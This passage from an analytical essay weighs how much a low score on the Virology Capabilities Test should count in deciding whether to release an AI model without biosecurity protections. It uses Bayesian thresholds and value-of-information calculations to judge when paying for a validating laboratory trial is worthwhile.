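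According to SecureBio, critics mainly object that benchmarks don't measure the obstacles attackers face. An unvalidated score can therefore mislead by looking more precise than it is. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, enough to measure a model's score to within about five percentage points. But the only large laboratory trial found that the effect of a group of high-scoring models on novices could be anywhere from about −9 to +7 points, and no trial of that size has tested a low-scoring model. A report that gives only the score and its margin of error omits the larger uncertainty about the model's effect on novices. SecureBio accepts much of this criticism and says the link between scores and potential harm is still poorly understood.

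SecureBio has the stronger argument on whether to run the tests. Even at 50% confidence in the link, a low score halves the probability of danger in the example, for a tiny fraction of the cost of a trial. But the critics make a better case about how much to conclude from that score, since treating it as fully valid would understate the danger fourfold. A low score shouldn't settle the matter just because nobody can supply stronger evidence before a release. The developer could also release the model with protections and remove them if better evidence arrives.

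The Bayesian calculation can also create false precision, because someone has to guess $v$, the confidence in the link. It is probably best used to work backwards to the lowest $v$ that would justify release, since people who can't agree on an exact value may still agree on whether it is above a given threshold. Suppose releasing a dangerous model without protections is 20 times as bad as protecting a harmless one. Releasing after one low score then makes sense only if $v$ is at least 52%. The threshold rises to 71% if it is 30 times as bad and 89% if it is 50 times as bad. Above 81 times, even complete confidence in the link would not justify release after one low score on this test.

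### When an anchor study is worth buying

A study is worth paying for only if at least one plausible result would change the decision. If a miss is 30 times as bad as a false alarm, releasing a model without protections is justified only when the chance of danger is below 3.2%. With 50% confidence in the link before the test and a low score, that chance is 4.9%, so the developer should protect the model.

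Now suppose a perfect study would reveal whether the link holds. There is a 58% chance that it does, in which case the danger falls to 1.2% and the developer can release the model without protections. Otherwise the danger is 10% and the protections stay. If $C$ is the cost of protecting a harmless model, the expected cost of the decision is $0.95C$ without the study and $0.59C$ with it:

$$\underbrace{0.951\,C}_{\text{protect anyway}}-\big(\underbrace{0.577\times0.0122\times30\,C}_{\text{link holds: release}}+\underbrace{0.423\times0.9\,C}_{\text{link fails: protect}}\big)\approx0.36\,C$$

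If unnecessary protections would cost $50 million in engineering and lost business, a perfect study is worth up to about $18 million. Real studies sometimes give wrong results, and their value falls quickly as their error rate rises.

| How often the study is right about the link | Effect on the decision | Most it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Always | A favourable result allows release | About $18 million |
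| 80% of the time | A favourable result allows release | About $5.5 million |
| 70% of the time | None, because the danger stays above 3.2% either way | Nothing |

The last row shows why a small trial may not be worth buying for this decision, even if it is realistic, carefully run and informative. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, well below the $5.5 million in the table, but it had so little chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds that a similar trial might not reach 80% accuracy. Paying for more participants can make such a trial worth buying.

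Learning about the link between the test and danger can also change the decision only if the stakes fall within a certain range. If a miss is less than nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer in the example should release the model even if the test is meaningless. If it is more than 81 times as bad, the developer should protect the model even if the test is perfectly valid. A trial of the new model itself might still be useful at the higher stakes, because it could lower the probability of danger further than the proxy alone can.

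These figures cover only one release. A validated link can serve several models before it expires, and developers that use the same test could share the cost, so a study that is too expensive for one company and one model may be good value for an industry body or a government. But delay reduces a study's value. If a model is the company's main product for six months and the results arrive after four, most of the benefit for that model is lost.

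A study's value depends on who is deciding. Under its current *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic plans to maintain or strengthen its existing protections against non-novel chemical and biological weapons whatever happens. Another trial finding no gain for novices would therefore probably not change how the company protects its next model, although a surprisingly large gain might. The same trial could matter a great deal to a developer about to publish the weights of a model with a low virology score, because the developer could not undo the release.
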